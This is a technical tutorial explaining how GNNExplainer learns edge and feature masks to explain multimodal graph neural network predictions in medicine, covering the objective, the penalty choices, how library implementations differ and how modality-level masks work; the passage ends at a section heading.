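# Explaining multimodal graph neural network predictions with GNNExplainer-style masks

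## How a graph neural network combines several kinds of patient data

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that operates on a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. In medicine, the nodes may represent patients, brain regions, genes or cells. The output is usually a diagnosis or a forecast, such as the probability that a person with mild memory problems will develop Alzheimer's disease. Many medical GNNs use more than one modality, or kind of data, such as a brain scan, gene expression (how active each gene is) and a few clinic measurements. The output doesn't show which of these inputs affected the prediction.

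GNNExplainer (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) starts from a trained GNN and a single prediction, and searches for a small part of the graph and a few input features that are enough to preserve that prediction. It does this by learning masks, which are sets of numbers from 0 to 1 that set how strongly each edge and feature counts. What a mask value means depends on what information passes along an edge, which varies widely among medical graphs.

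### One round of message passing

Every node starts with a list of numbers, its features. For a patient these might be age, the volume of the hippocampus (a brain structure important for memory) and the expression of a few hundred genes. The GNN then updates each node from its neighbours, a step known as message passing. Ying and colleagues break one layer of a GNN into three operations:

$$m_{ij}^{l} = \mathrm{MSG}(h_i^{l-1},\, h_j^{l-1},\, r_{ij})$$

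$$M_i^{l} = \mathrm{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l} : j \in N(i)\})$$

$$h_i^{l} = \mathrm{UPDATE}(M_i^{l},\, h_i^{l-1})$$

Here $h_i^{l-1}$ is the list of numbers stored at node $i$ before layer $l$, $r_{ij}$ describes the relation between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. MSG computes one message per neighbour, AGG combines the messages into one, and UPDATE merges the result with $h_i^{l-1}$.

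For example, suppose a patient has a single feature with the value 0.2 and two neighbours with the values 0.8 and 0.6. Each message is the neighbour's value, AGG takes the mean of the messages, and UPDATE averages that mean with the patient's own value. The mean is 0.7, so the patient's new value is 0.45. If an edge mask gives the edge to the first neighbour a value of 0.5, that neighbour's message falls to 0.4, the mean falls to 0.5, and the patient's new value is 0.35.

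Real layers also multiply by learned weights and apply a nonlinear function. The graph convolutional network, a very common design, fits the whole layer into one line, which Sadeghi, Hajati and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable graph-based models on multimodal biomedical data integration*, give as

$$H^{l+1} = \phi^{l}(A H^{l} \theta^{l})$$

where $H^{l}$ stacks the features of all nodes, $A$ is the adjacency matrix (a table of which nodes have an edge between them, and how strong it is), $\theta^{l}$ holds the learned weights and $\phi^{l}$ is the nonlinear function. In these terms an edge mask scales the entries of $A$, and a feature mask scales the columns of the starting matrix $H^{0}$.

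The choice of AGG affects which information about the neighbours is kept. Bahi (2026) points out in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that a sum reflects how many neighbours a node has, a mean loses that count, and a maximum keeps only the largest value. After one layer, a node's numbers reflect its direct neighbours, and after $L$ layers they reflect everything within $L$ steps and nothing further away. Ying and colleagues call this region the node's computation graph. Since it fully determines the prediction, an explanation can ignore the rest of the graph. The region tends to extend only a few steps, because stacking many layers pushes all the nodes towards the same values and reduces accuracy.

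### What the nodes and edges stand for

In *Graph neural networks in Alzheimer's disease diagnosis*, Ali, Piana and colleagues (2025) reviewed 73 studies and divided their graphs into population graphs, in which each node is a person, and subject-level graphs, in which each node is a region of one person's brain. Outside neurology, researchers also build graphs of the cells on a tissue slide and graphs of genes and proteins. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2026) surveyed the gene and protein graphs in *Graph Learning in Bioinformatics*.

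| A node is | An edge means | How researchers usually draw it |
|---|---|---|
| a patient | the two patients resemble each other | similarity in age, sex, scan site, imaging or test scores, keeping only the strongest links |
| a brain region | activity in the two regions rises and falls together, or nerve fibres connect them | correlation between functional MRI signals, or fibre tracking in diffusion imaging |
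| a protein | the two proteins interact, physically or functionally | laboratory measurements and computational inference |
| a gene in a regulatory network | one gene activates or represses the other | inference from expression data or from experiments that disturb the genes |
| a cell in a tissue sample | the two cells lie close together | distance on the slide |

Population graphs leave the most to the researcher's judgment. A typical recipe, in Bahi's notation, multiplies two similarities:

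$$A_{ij} = k_{\mathrm{ph}}(c_i, c_j)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)$$

with $c$ for non-imaging data such as age and sex, and $x$ for imaging features. Because the two terms multiply, an edge is strong only when two patients are alike on both counts. No similarity measure is obviously the correct one, though, and another choice produces another graph and often another result. Edges based on demographics can also entrench demographic patterns in the predictions.

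Researchers building a brain graph must choose a cut-off for turning continuous correlations into edges. This choice measurably changes the results, but few studies justify it. Functional and structural connections between the same two regions may also differ.

The meaning of a high mask value depends on the source of the edge. A high value on an edge between two patients indicates, at most, a resemblance that the researchers defined, whereas one on an edge between two proteins indicates a relation that biologists recorded independently of the patients in the study, although the databases are noisy and incomplete.

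### Predicting for a node or for a whole graph

Each kind of graph is usually used for a different task. In node prediction, each patient is one node, and the GNN predicts missing labels from neighbouring labelled patients. In graph prediction, each patient is an entire graph, and the GNN assigns one label to the whole graph. Graph prediction needs an extra step, called pooling or readout, which condenses all the final node values into a single list, commonly by taking their average, sum or maximum.

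When a GNN classifies a patient's brain graph, the explanation contains only that patient's data. If the patient is instead a node in a population graph, the explanation may consist mostly of other patients' data. For example, the prediction may rest on the scans of four patients of similar age from the same hospital.

A patient who arrives after training is not in the population graph, so the hospital must either rebuild the graph and retrain the model or use a design such as GraphSAGE, which learns a rule for combining sampled neighbours and can apply it to a new node. If the builders used the outcome labels or the complete dataset to draw the edges, information from the test patients can also leak into training. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* raises this risk even for cases where the node features were kept separate.

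### Where the modalities enter

The simplest way to combine modalities is to join them into one long feature vector before any learning. *Multimodal AI in high-grade serous ovarian cancer* (2026) writes this early fusion as $M = [M_1 | M_2 | \dots | M_n]$, where each $M_i$ is the data from one modality. Without preprocessing, this works only for data already in tables, such as clinical variables or some molecular profiles. A scan must first be converted into a list of measurements, such as the volume of each brain region. The advantage is that the GNN can learn relations between modalities from the first layer.

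Alternatively, each modality can have its own branch of the network. MOGONET, a model that Sadeghi and colleagues rebuilt to classify Alzheimer's disease, has one branch for gene expression, one for DNA methylation (chemical tags on DNA that influence gene activity) and one for microRNA (short RNA molecules that regulate genes). Each branch is a graph network that makes its own prediction, and a final step combines the three predictions. This approach, called late fusion, lets developers train the branches separately, but it can miss finer interactions between modalities because it combines the branches only at the end.

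Most published models merge their branches earlier than that. Vaida and Huang (2026), in *Multimodal graph neural networks in healthcare*, classified 85 studies and found that 69 of them, or 81%, used intermediate fusion, in which a separate encoder processes each modality and the results merge partway through the network, often inside the graph layers. Thirteen used early fusion, two a hybrid, and only one late fusion. These counts are approximate because the reviewers relied on each study's own description of its model and warn that they may have misclassified mixed designs, but the lead of intermediate fusion is too large for such errors to reverse. Intermediate fusion also makes a model harder to explain, because after the merge a single hidden value may combine information from the scan, the genes and the clinical record.

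A third option is to give each modality its own type of node. Such a heterogeneous graph might contain genes, proteins, drugs and diseases, with different types of edge for "binds to", "treats" and "is associated with". The graph's structure then represents the modalities as much as the features do, so the edge mask contains much of the information about which modality mattered. To allow for this, Ying and colleagues give each edge type a separate set of mask values.

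Data can also enter the model through the edges alone. In many population graphs, imaging data are stored as node features, while age, sex and scan site only determine which patients are connected. A feature mask therefore cannot show that age is important, even though age affects which patients exchange messages. When edges are based on similarity between node features, removing a modality also changes the edges, which makes it hard to measure that modality's importance fairly.

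### What makes an explanation good

For example, a 71-year-old patient has mild memory problems. A GNN combines the patient's MRI scan, gene expression and cognitive tests, and estimates a 0.85 probability of progression to Alzheimer's disease.

A post-hoc explainer analyzes a trained model without changing its weights, for example to tell a neurologist why the model's output is 0.85. In the GNNExplainer family, the explanation is a mask, which might assign 0.9 to hippocampal volume and 0.1 to the expression of some gene. Masking a feature out means replacing it with a baseline value, such as zero or the average over all patients.

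Sufficiency means that the selected parts alone preserve the prediction. If hippocampal volume and two test scores still yield a probability of about 0.85 with everything else masked out, they are sufficient. Necessity means that removing the selected parts changes the prediction. If the probability drops to 0.3 when hippocampal volume is removed, hippocampal volume is necessary. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) takes both terms from ordinary logic. If S implies N, then S is sufficient for N, and N is necessary for S because S cannot hold without N.

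An explanation can be sufficient without being necessary when modalities overlap, as they often do in medicine. Suppose hippocampal volume alone keeps the patient's probability at 0.85, and the memory score alone does too. Each is then sufficient, so neither is necessary. GNNExplainer's objective rewards sufficiency, so its mask could keep hippocampal volume and discard the memory score without showing that the memory score would have worked equally well. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) scores both properties and takes their harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. An explanation with 0.9 for sufficiency and 0.1 for necessity gets 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5.

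That combined score is one attempt to measure faithfulness, the agreement between an explanation and what the model computes. If the patient's 0.85 depends heavily on which scanner took the image, a faithful explanation has to include the scanner. Plausibility is agreement with what experts or earlier studies consider relevant. For example, a neurologist will accept hippocampal shrinkage as a reason because it is a familiar sign of Alzheimer's disease. An explanation that highlights the hippocampus when the prediction really depends on the scanner is plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), written about language models, suggests that this may be the worst combination. In a clinic, a convincing reason discourages people from checking further.

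GNN researchers often measure an explanation's plausibility against a known pattern in the data. For example, *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* (2026) scores explanations by how well they recover the nodes annotated as the correct answer. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, object to treating such a score as the test of an explanation, because an explanation should reflect the model, and the model may have learned patterns other than the ones people labelled. The objection is fair for clinical data, where no annotated answer exists and explanations tend to be called correct when they match the existing literature.

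Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when it should. If the explainer ranks the hippocampus first in one run and an obscure gene first in the next, for the same patient and the same model, the neurologist has no basis for acting on either result. Nerini and colleagues use the term only for repeated runs on identical input. A broader definition also covers stability under small changes to the patient's data and after retraining the model.

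### What the model used, what predicts the outcome and what causes the disease

Even a faithful and stable explanation answers only one of several questions a clinician might have, such as what the model used, what predicts the outcome in the data, and what causes the disease. For example, suppose the activity of two genes, A and B, nearly always rises and falls together, and a GNN's prediction depends on A alone. The model used A, since changing only B doesn't affect the prediction. But because the two genes are so closely correlated, B predicts the outcome in the data about as well as A does. Possibly neither gene causes the disease, if the illness itself altered the activity of both.

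Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguished the first two questions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a paper on Shapley values, which use game theory to divide a prediction among its inputs. They argued that neither question is the right one in general, and a different choice did better in each of their two examples, credit scoring and biological discovery. A biologist looking for genes worth studying would want B on the list, while an engineer checking a model for faults would not. The distinction still applies to newer methods such as *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which estimates feature importance without access to the model and so can only be true to the data. GNNExplainer-style masks come from running the trained model repeatedly, so they bear on what the model used.

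Neither can establish causation. Deng and colleagues describe GNNs as tools for narrowing down which experiments to run, not as substitutes for biochemical or cellular validation. Such validation is needed even for gene regulatory networks, whose edges represent causal influence. A high mask value on the edge from one gene to another means that the prediction depends on that edge being in the graph. Laboratory experiments are still needed to test whether the first gene regulates the second in this patient, and whether that has anything to do with the disease.

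## Learning the edge and feature masks

GNNExplainer learns its masks by gradient descent, the procedure also used to train neural networks. It runs the model, measures an error, adjusts the mask values slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights instead. Each prediction needs a separate optimization, so explaining the predictions for 200 patients takes 200 optimizations.

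### The objective

Write $G_c$ for a patient's computation graph and $X_c$ for the features of the nodes in it. In the experiments that Ying and colleagues ran, these graphs had fewer than 100 nodes. An explanation is a smaller graph $G_S$ inside $G_c$, together with its features $X_S$. The aim is to choose the $G_S$ that has the highest mutual information with the prediction:

$$\max_{G_S} MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

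$Y$ is the predicted label and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If there are two classes and one has probability $p$, the entropy is $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$, using natural logarithms. It is 0.69 at $p=0.5$, 0.42 at $p=0.85$ and 0.06 at $p=0.99$. Mutual information is how much knowing the subgraph reduces uncertainty about $Y$.

Since the trained network doesn't change, $H(Y)$ is a constant, and maximizing the whole expression is the same as minimizing its second term, the conditional entropy:

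$$H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S) = -\mathbb{E}_{Y \mid G_S, X_S}\left[\log P_\Phi(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)\right]$$

$P_\Phi$ is the probability that the trained network $\Phi$ computes from the subgraph alone. The size limit $|G_S| \leq K_M$ keeps the explanation compact.

Taken literally, this objective rewards a confident prediction of either class, because entropy is low in both cases. A subgraph that changed the patient's predicted probability from 0.85 to 0.15 would score the same as one that left it at 0.85, and a subgraph that changed it to 0.01 would score better than both. The loss that GNNExplainer uses in practice avoids this by fixing the class in advance.

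### From subgraphs to soft masks

GNNExplainer lets each edge be partly present, with a strength between 0 and 1, so that gradient descent can adjust all the edges at once. Trying every subgraph would be impractical, because a computation graph with only 30 edges has more than a billion subsets of edges.

To justify this, Ying and colleagues treat the explanation as a random graph drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{G}$, in which each edge appears with some probability. The objective is then the average entropy over all the graphs that might come up. Computing that average would be slow, so they replace it with a single run of the network on the average graph, where an edge with a probability of 0.5 simply has half its strength:

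$$\min_{\mathcal{G}} \mathbb{E}_{G_S \sim \mathcal{G}}\, H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S) \;\;\longrightarrow\;\; \min_{\mathcal{G}} H(Y \mid G = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{G}}[G_S], X = X_S)$$

This step assumes convexity. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. For convex functions, Jensen's inequality relates the average of the outputs to the output at the average input. Neural networks are not convex in general, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails. They defend the step empirically, reporting that with suitable penalties the optimization often reached a local minimum (a point that no small change improves) that gave a good explanation.

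Even with convexity, Jensen's inequality would make the new expression a lower bound on the old one, not an upper bound as Ying and colleagues state. For example, suppose one neighbour adds 2.0 to a logit, the number that the network converts into a probability, and the error is $-\log p$. The error is 0.13 with the edge and 0.69 without it, so the average over the two graphs is 0.41. A single run with the edge at half strength gives 0.31. A low error at half strength therefore doesn't ensure a low average over real subgraphs, which either contain the edge or don't. The relaxation is a heuristic, and the argument for using it depends on how well the resulting masks perform.

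The second simplification is that the distribution treats every edge as independent of the others, which statisticians call a mean-field approximation. It therefore can't express "keep exactly one of these two neighbours", which a clinician might want to know when both carry the same information. If each neighbour's edge has a probability of 0.5, a quarter of the random graphs contain neither.

GNNExplainer learns an unrestricted number $M_{jk}$ for each edge and passes it through the sigmoid function, $\sigma(M) = 1/(1+e^{-M})$, to get a mask value between 0 and 1. An $M$ of 0 gives a mask value of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88 and −2 gives 0.12. The masked graph is $A_c \odot \sigma(M)$, where $A_c$ is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. An edge that wasn't in the original graph has an entry of 0 in $A_c$, so it can't appear in the explanation.

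### The loss and its penalties

In practice Ying and colleagues minimize the cross-entropy for one chosen class $y$:

$$\min_{M} -\log P_\Phi(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M), X = X_c)$$

The result explains the model's prediction if $y$ is the predicted class, and shows what would lead the model to the correct answer if $y$ is the true label. The software library PyTorch Geometric (PyG) offers both options in *explainer.py*, where they are called "model" and "phenomenon". They coincide when the model is right. But if the model gives a patient a 0.85 probability of Alzheimer's disease and the patient never develops it, the "phenomenon" option looks for inputs that favour "no Alzheimer's", which doesn't explain the 0.85.

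The target is the class itself, equivalent to a probability of 1, so a mask that raises the patient's probability for that class from 0.85 to 0.95 scores better than one that keeps it at 0.85. For models that predict a quantity, such as months of survival, PyG's *base.py* uses the squared difference from the original output, which means a masked prediction that is too high also counts as an error.

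Cross-entropy alone would give little reason to drop an edge that does no harm, so GNNExplainer adds penalties. The full objective in DGL, another library for building GNNs, is

$$-\log P_\Phi(y) + \alpha_1 S(m) + \alpha_2 H(m) + \beta_1 S(F) + \beta_2 H(F)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, and $m$ and $F$ are the edge and feature mask values after the sigmoid. The size terms $S(m)$ and $S(F)$ are penalties that increase with the mask values. The entropy terms $H(m)$ and $H(F)$ are largest when a mask value is 0.5 and zero when it is 0 or 1, so they push values above 0.5 upwards and values below 0.5 downwards. This makes the final mask easier to read, but it also reinforces whichever side of 0.5 an edge is already on, even if only the random starting mask put it there.

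### A patient with three neighbours

Suppose three neighbours contribute +2.0, +0.5 and −1.0 to a patient's logit, and nothing else does. The logit is 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.82. The size penalty is 0.1 per edge, and we leave out the entropy term.

| Neighbours kept | Logit | Probability | Cross-entropy | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
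| +2.0 and +0.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| +2.0 only | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| +0.5 only | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| none | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.69 |

The best mask is 1, 0, 0, even when fractional values are allowed. It removes the neighbour at −1.0 because keeping it would lower the probability of the predicted class and add a penalty of 0.1. It also removes the neighbour at +0.5, although that neighbour supports the prediction. With the strong neighbour already kept, adding the weak one lowers the cross-entropy by only about 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 penalty.

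A mask value of 0 doesn't show whether an edge opposed the prediction or supported it by less than the penalty for keeping the edge. The mask also depends on the size of that penalty, which the analyst chooses. At 0.005 per edge, the usual software default, the weak neighbour's support easily exceeds the penalty, and the best mask becomes 1, 1, 0, even though the model and the patient haven't changed.

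### The feature mask

An edge mask shows which neighbours matter but not which of their features do. GNNExplainer therefore learns a second mask, $F$, with one value per feature, at the same time. In the original method, all nodes in the explanation share $F$, so in a population graph a single value for hippocampal volume applies to both the patient and the neighbours.

The simplest design would multiply each feature by its mask value. The size penalty then drives down the mask values of features the network doesn't use, because setting them to zero doesn't change the prediction. If the network relies on a feature, setting it to zero usually lowers the probability of the predicted class, so its mask value stays high.

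Multiplying features by a mask fails when an important feature is at or near zero. For example, suppose a tumour has lost a gene, so the gene's expression is 0, while most other patients have a value around 5. The model predicts a poor outcome because of that 0. Multiplying 0 by any mask value still gives 0, so masking the gene doesn't change the prediction. The size penalty therefore removes the gene from the explanation, even though the prediction depends on it.

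Ying and colleagues solve this by blending each feature with a value drawn from the data:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F, \qquad \sum_j F_j \leq K_F$$

$Z$ is a random draw from the values that the feature takes across the nodes, and $K_F$ caps the number of features in the explanation. The feature keeps its real value when $F_j$ is 1 and takes the drawn value when $F_j$ is 0. If the draw for the lost gene is 5, a mask value of 0 now gives the model a 5, and a mask value of 0.4 gives it a 3. The probability of a poor outcome falls in both cases, so the optimization favors keeping the gene. Because the formula separates the random draw from the mask, the gradient of the loss with respect to each $F_j$ can still be computed.

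Li and Saúde (2020), in *Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification*, describe a version of the method that draws the random $Z$ only once, before the optimization starts. They point out that a different draw may lead to a different mask, and that repeating the optimization for many draws takes a long time. They instead drop one feature at a time and average the change in the prediction over many random replacements. This takes little computation because it only requires running the model, with no mask to learn.

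Later descriptions of GNNExplainer often omit the sampled baseline. For instance, *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Spinelli, Scardapane and Uncini, 2021) presents both masks as plain multiplication.

### What common software does differently

DGL also multiplies each feature by its mask value, as does the code in PyG's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.gnn_explainer*. A researcher who runs either library with its standard settings is therefore using a baseline of zero, regardless of what the 2019 paper describes. If the developers standardized the features, zero is the average in the training data. That is a more sensible replacement, but the mask can then miss the importance of a feature in patients whose values are close to average.

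PyG can miss features with the value 0 entirely. During the first step, it records which mask entries have a gradient of exactly zero, and it later sets those entries to 0 in the output to exclude parts of the graph that can't affect the prediction. But when every node has its own feature mask, which is one of PyG's options, a feature with the value 0 always has a zero gradient under multiplication. The lost gene in the example above would therefore get a score of exactly 0, however heavily the model relied on it.

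The numerical settings differ as well. The table includes DIG, a third library with its own implementation.

| Setting | Ying and colleagues | DGL and PyG | DIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| optimization steps | 100–300 | 100 | 100 |
| edge size weight | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| edge entropy weight | not stated | 1.0 | 0.001 |
| feature size weight | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
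| feature entropy weight | not stated | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ying and colleagues also used a penalty, with a weight of 0.5, based on the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the nodes connect. DGL and PyG have no such term. The libraries differ most in the edge entropy weight, which is a thousand times smaller in DIG. A methods section that reports "GNNExplainer with default settings" is therefore incomplete unless it names the library and version.

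DGL and PyG sum the edge mask values to get the size penalty but average the entropy over the edges, so the size penalty grows with the number of edges. With a weight of 0.005 and every mask value at 0.5, the penalty is 0.05 for 20 edges and 2.5 for 1,000. The second figure is well above the cross-entropy of 0.16 for a prediction of 0.85, so the explainer may discard edges mainly because there are so many of them. The recommendation in PyG's code notes is to adjust the weight to the average number of neighbours per node, which matters for brain graphs because they can be dense.

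The number of steps deserves as much attention as the penalties because it limits how far the mask values can move. All these implementations use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each gradient so that a single step is rarely larger than the learning rate. With 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the logit behind a mask value can move by about 1, so a mask value that starts at 0.5 can only reach about 0.27 or 0.73. With the learning rate of 0.001 that Ying and colleagues report, even 300 steps would only allow values between about 0.43 and 0.57.

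In the three-neighbour example, with the same size penalty of 0.1, no entropy term and every mask value starting at 0.5, 100 default steps give mask values of about 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The best mask is still 1, 0, 0. The weak neighbour's value has risen because, while all the edges are at half strength, raising it reduces the prediction loss by more than it increases the size penalty. This reverses only once the probability passes 0.80, at about the 100th step. Stopping there would make the weak neighbour look nearly as important as the strong one.

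Something similar happens with features in an example from DGL's documentation, where the seven feature mask values for a prediction about a molecule are all between 0.24 and 0.30. Any feature's mask value would end up roughly there if the size penalty pushed it steadily down for 100 steps from a random start near 0.5. The differences between the seven may come almost entirely from their random starting values. PyG's tutorial *Explaining Graph Neural Networks* uses 200 steps, which widens the reachable range to about 0.12 to 0.88. It is safer to plot the loss and continue until it stops falling.

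Two further details can spoil an analysis without producing an error message. In older versions of PyG, all GNNExplainer objects shared one set of penalty weights. jeffguy (2025), a contributor to the library, showed that creating a second explainer with a different setting also changed the first, and supplied a fix that May. A researcher who created two explainers before running either, to compare penalty weights, could have run both with the same weight. DGL passes the mask to the model through the edge-weight argument. If the edges of a patient graph already have similarity weights, the model's code must multiply them by the mask, or the mask will replace them instead of scaling them.

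### From mask values to a subgraph

The optimization gives every edge a number, and a threshold is needed to turn these numbers into a subgraph. Ying and colleagues use the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of at least the chosen size $K_M$. They include all tied edges, then keep only the connected piece that contains the node whose prediction they are explaining.

DGL returns the unthresholded mask, as does PyG by default. PyG's *config.py* also lists three alternatives: set values below a cut-off to 0 and the rest to 1, keep the $k$ largest values unchanged, or set the $k$ largest to 1. Keeping the ten largest always produces ten edges, even if the prediction depends on only one. Setting those ten values to 1 also hides how close the eleventh was to the tenth.

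Ying and colleagues argue that thresholding the edge mask tends to leave a small connected subgraph, because an edge with no path to the patient can't influence the prediction. Li and Saúde object that the top $k$ edges may not connect to the patient at all. The first argument holds while the mask is soft, but thresholding can cause the problem Li and Saúde describe. In a soft mask, an edge with a value of 0.4 still passes information, so a more distant edge behind it can have a value of 0.9. A cut-off at 0.5 then removes the nearer edge and disconnects the distant one from the patient. Li and Saúde add a penalty designed to keep at least one edge that reaches the patient, whereas the procedure of Ying and colleagues discards the disconnected piece. The remaining subgraph may no longer preserve the prediction, so the analyst should run the model again on it.

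### Whole graphs and whole classes

For a model that classifies entire graphs, such as one brain graph per patient, the optimization is the same except that the mask covers every edge in the graph. The explanation no longer has to be connected, because the pooling step combines all the nodes regardless of the paths between them. Ying and colleagues suggest keeping only the largest connected piece when the subject calls for it, as in chemistry, where a functional group is a set of bonded atoms. In a brain graph, this would wrongly discard one group of regions if the prediction depends on two separate groups.

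A doctor or researcher may also want to know what a model looks for in all patients with a certain diagnosis. For this, Ying and colleagues build a prototype of the class. They select a reference node whose internal representation is closest to the class average, and match the explanations of other nodes to the reference node's explanation by minimizing

$$\min_P |P^T A_v P - A^*| + |P^T X_v - X^*|$$

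where $A_v$ and $X_v$ are the edges and features of the explanation to be matched, $A^*$ and $X^*$ are those of the reference, and $P$ is a table of which node corresponds to which. The prototype is the median of the matched graphs. In a test on molecules that cause mutations, it contained the NO₂ group, a known cause.

Matching is difficult because finding the largest pattern shared by several graphs is computationally hard, and Ying and colleagues describe their solution as a first attempt that needs more research. Brain graphs avoid this problem if every patient has the same list of regions, because the nodes already correspond. The median can also hide a sizeable subgroup. If a connection appears in the explanations of 40% of patients and is absent from the rest, its median is 0, so the prototype omits it.

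### The 2019 experiments

To test whether the masks find the right edges, Ying and colleagues built four graphs for which they knew the right edges. They made each graph by attaching small patterns, or motifs, to a larger base graph, then trained a GNN to predict each node's role.

| Dataset | Base graph | Planted motif |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | random graph of 300 nodes in which a few nodes have many links | 80 "houses" of five nodes |
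| BA-Community | two BA-Shapes graphs joined together, with node features | the same houses |
| Tree-Cycles | binary tree with eight levels | 80 rings of six nodes |
| Tree-Grid | the same kind of tree | 3-by-3 grids |

In BA-Shapes, a node's class depends on whether it is at the top, middle or bottom of a house-shaped motif, or outside any house. The correct explanation for a node in a house is therefore that house. Ying and colleagues treated the evaluation as binary classification of edges and measured how well the importance scores distinguished edges in the motif from other edges.

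GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than two alternative methods, and up to 43.0% more accurate on Tree-Grid, the hardest of the four synthetic datasets. One alternative used gradients, which measure how strongly a tiny change to each edge affects the model's loss. The other used attention weights, which some GNNs learn during training to decide how much each neighbour counts.

The comparison favours GNNExplainer in some respects. Attention weights exist only in one type of network, so Ying and colleagues had to train a separate model for that method, and part of the difference in results may come from the model. Attention weights are also the same for every node's prediction, which puts them at a disadvantage in a test of individual explanations. Most importantly, the researchers set the explanation size $K_M$ to the true size of the motif. This makes a motif such as a five-node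 house easier to isolate, but nobody knows the right size for a real patient. Other researchers have questioned whether planted motifs are a fair standard for judging explanations.

The two real datasets, which had no known correct explanations, were 4,337 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium and 2,000 Reddit discussion threads. The researchers set $K_M$ to 10 and inspected example explanations. In the molecules, GNNExplainer highlighted carbon rings and the NH₂ and NO₂ groups, which chemists already associated with mutations. In question-and-answer threads, it highlighted two or three users who each replied to many others. These results are plausible, but without a measured score it is hard to tell how typical the examples are.

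The feature mask has the least evidence behind it. The accuracy figures of 17.1% and 43.0% cover only edges. For features, Ying and colleagues show one molecule and one node from BA-Community. In both cases, GNNExplainer picked out the relevant features, while the gradient method also gave high scores to irrelevant ones. None of the six datasets contained patient data or combined several modalities, but the feature mask often provides most of the explanation in a clinical model with scans, genes and test scores.

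## Giving each modality its own feature mask

A clinical model might combine a thousand gene expression values with ten clinic measurements, such as memory scores. A single feature mask over all 1,010 numbers applies the same penalty to each, although a gene and a memory score may contribute very different amounts. With a separate mask for each modality, the analyst can choose a different penalty and baseline value for each.

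Suppose there are $K$ modalities. For modality $k$, $X^{(k)}$ holds the features, $Z^{(k)}$ the baseline values and $F^{(k)}$ the mask values. The model receives the blended features

$$\tilde X^{(k)} = Z^{(k)} + (X^{(k)} - Z^{(k)}) \odot F^{(k)}$$

and the explainer minimizes

$$-\log P_\Phi\big(y \mid A_c \odot m,\ \tilde X^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde X^{(K)}\big) + \alpha_1 S(m) + \alpha_2 H(m) + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\beta_k S(F^{(k)}) + \gamma_k H(F^{(k)})\right]$$

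As before, $m$ is the edge mask, $S$ the size penalty and $H$ the entropy penalty. The weight $\beta_k$ controls how strongly the loss penalizes keeping features from modality $k$. If the weights are the same for every modality and the penalties are sums, this loss equals the loss for one mask over the concatenated features. Splitting the mask therefore changes the explanation only if the analyst changes something else too, usually the penalty.

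### How the penalty shifts the balance between modalities

Suppose each of the thousand genes adds 0.002 to a patient's logit, one of the ten clinical features adds 1.0, and the other nine add nothing. The logit is then 3.0, and two thirds of it comes from the genes. Masking out a feature removes its contribution. We ignore the edges and the entropy terms. The table compares a penalty of 0.005 per mask entry with a penalty of 0.05 times each modality's mean mask value.

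| Features kept | Logit | Cross-entropy | Total loss, 0.005 per entry | Total loss, 0.05 times each mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all genes and the clinical feature | 3.0 | 0.05 | 5.05 | 0.10 |
| all genes | 2.0 | 0.13 | 5.13 | 0.18 |
| the clinical feature | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| none | 0.0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With a penalty of 0.005 per mask entry, the best mask drops every gene. Whatever else the mask keeps, keeping a gene adds 0.002 to the logit, which reduces the cross-entropy by at most 0.001, less than the gene's penalty. With the penalty on the mean, keeping a gene adds only 0.00005 to the penalty, because its mask value is one of a thousand in the average, and the best mask keeps every gene.

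For the same model and patient, one paper could thus report that the prediction depends on a single clinical measurement, and another that it depends on a thousand genes. Modality totals vary with the penalty, so they mean little unless the researchers state which penalty they used.

The change from one result to the other is gradual. With the clinical feature in place, the explainer drops all the genes if the penalty is above about 0.00054 per gene and keeps them all at full strength if it is below about 0.000095. At 0.0002, every gene has a mask value of about 0.6. An analyst can run the explainer over a range of penalties and report the penalty at which each modality drops out.

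Using the mean doesn't make the comparison neutral either. If the weight is 1.0 instead of 0.05, each gene adds 0.001 to the penalty, and all the genes disappear from the explanation again. The penalty on each gene also depends on how many genes are in the panel, so adding 9,000 irrelevant genes would cut the penalty on each relevant one to a tenth.

To compare modalities directly, the analyst can give each one a single mask value, or gate, that scales all its features together, so the thousand genes count as one item. In the example, both gates stay fully open with a penalty of 0.04 per gate. When the penalty is 0.15, only the gene gate stays open, which fits the genes' larger share of the logit. The analyst still needs a feature mask to identify individual genes.

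### One mask over joined features, or one per branch

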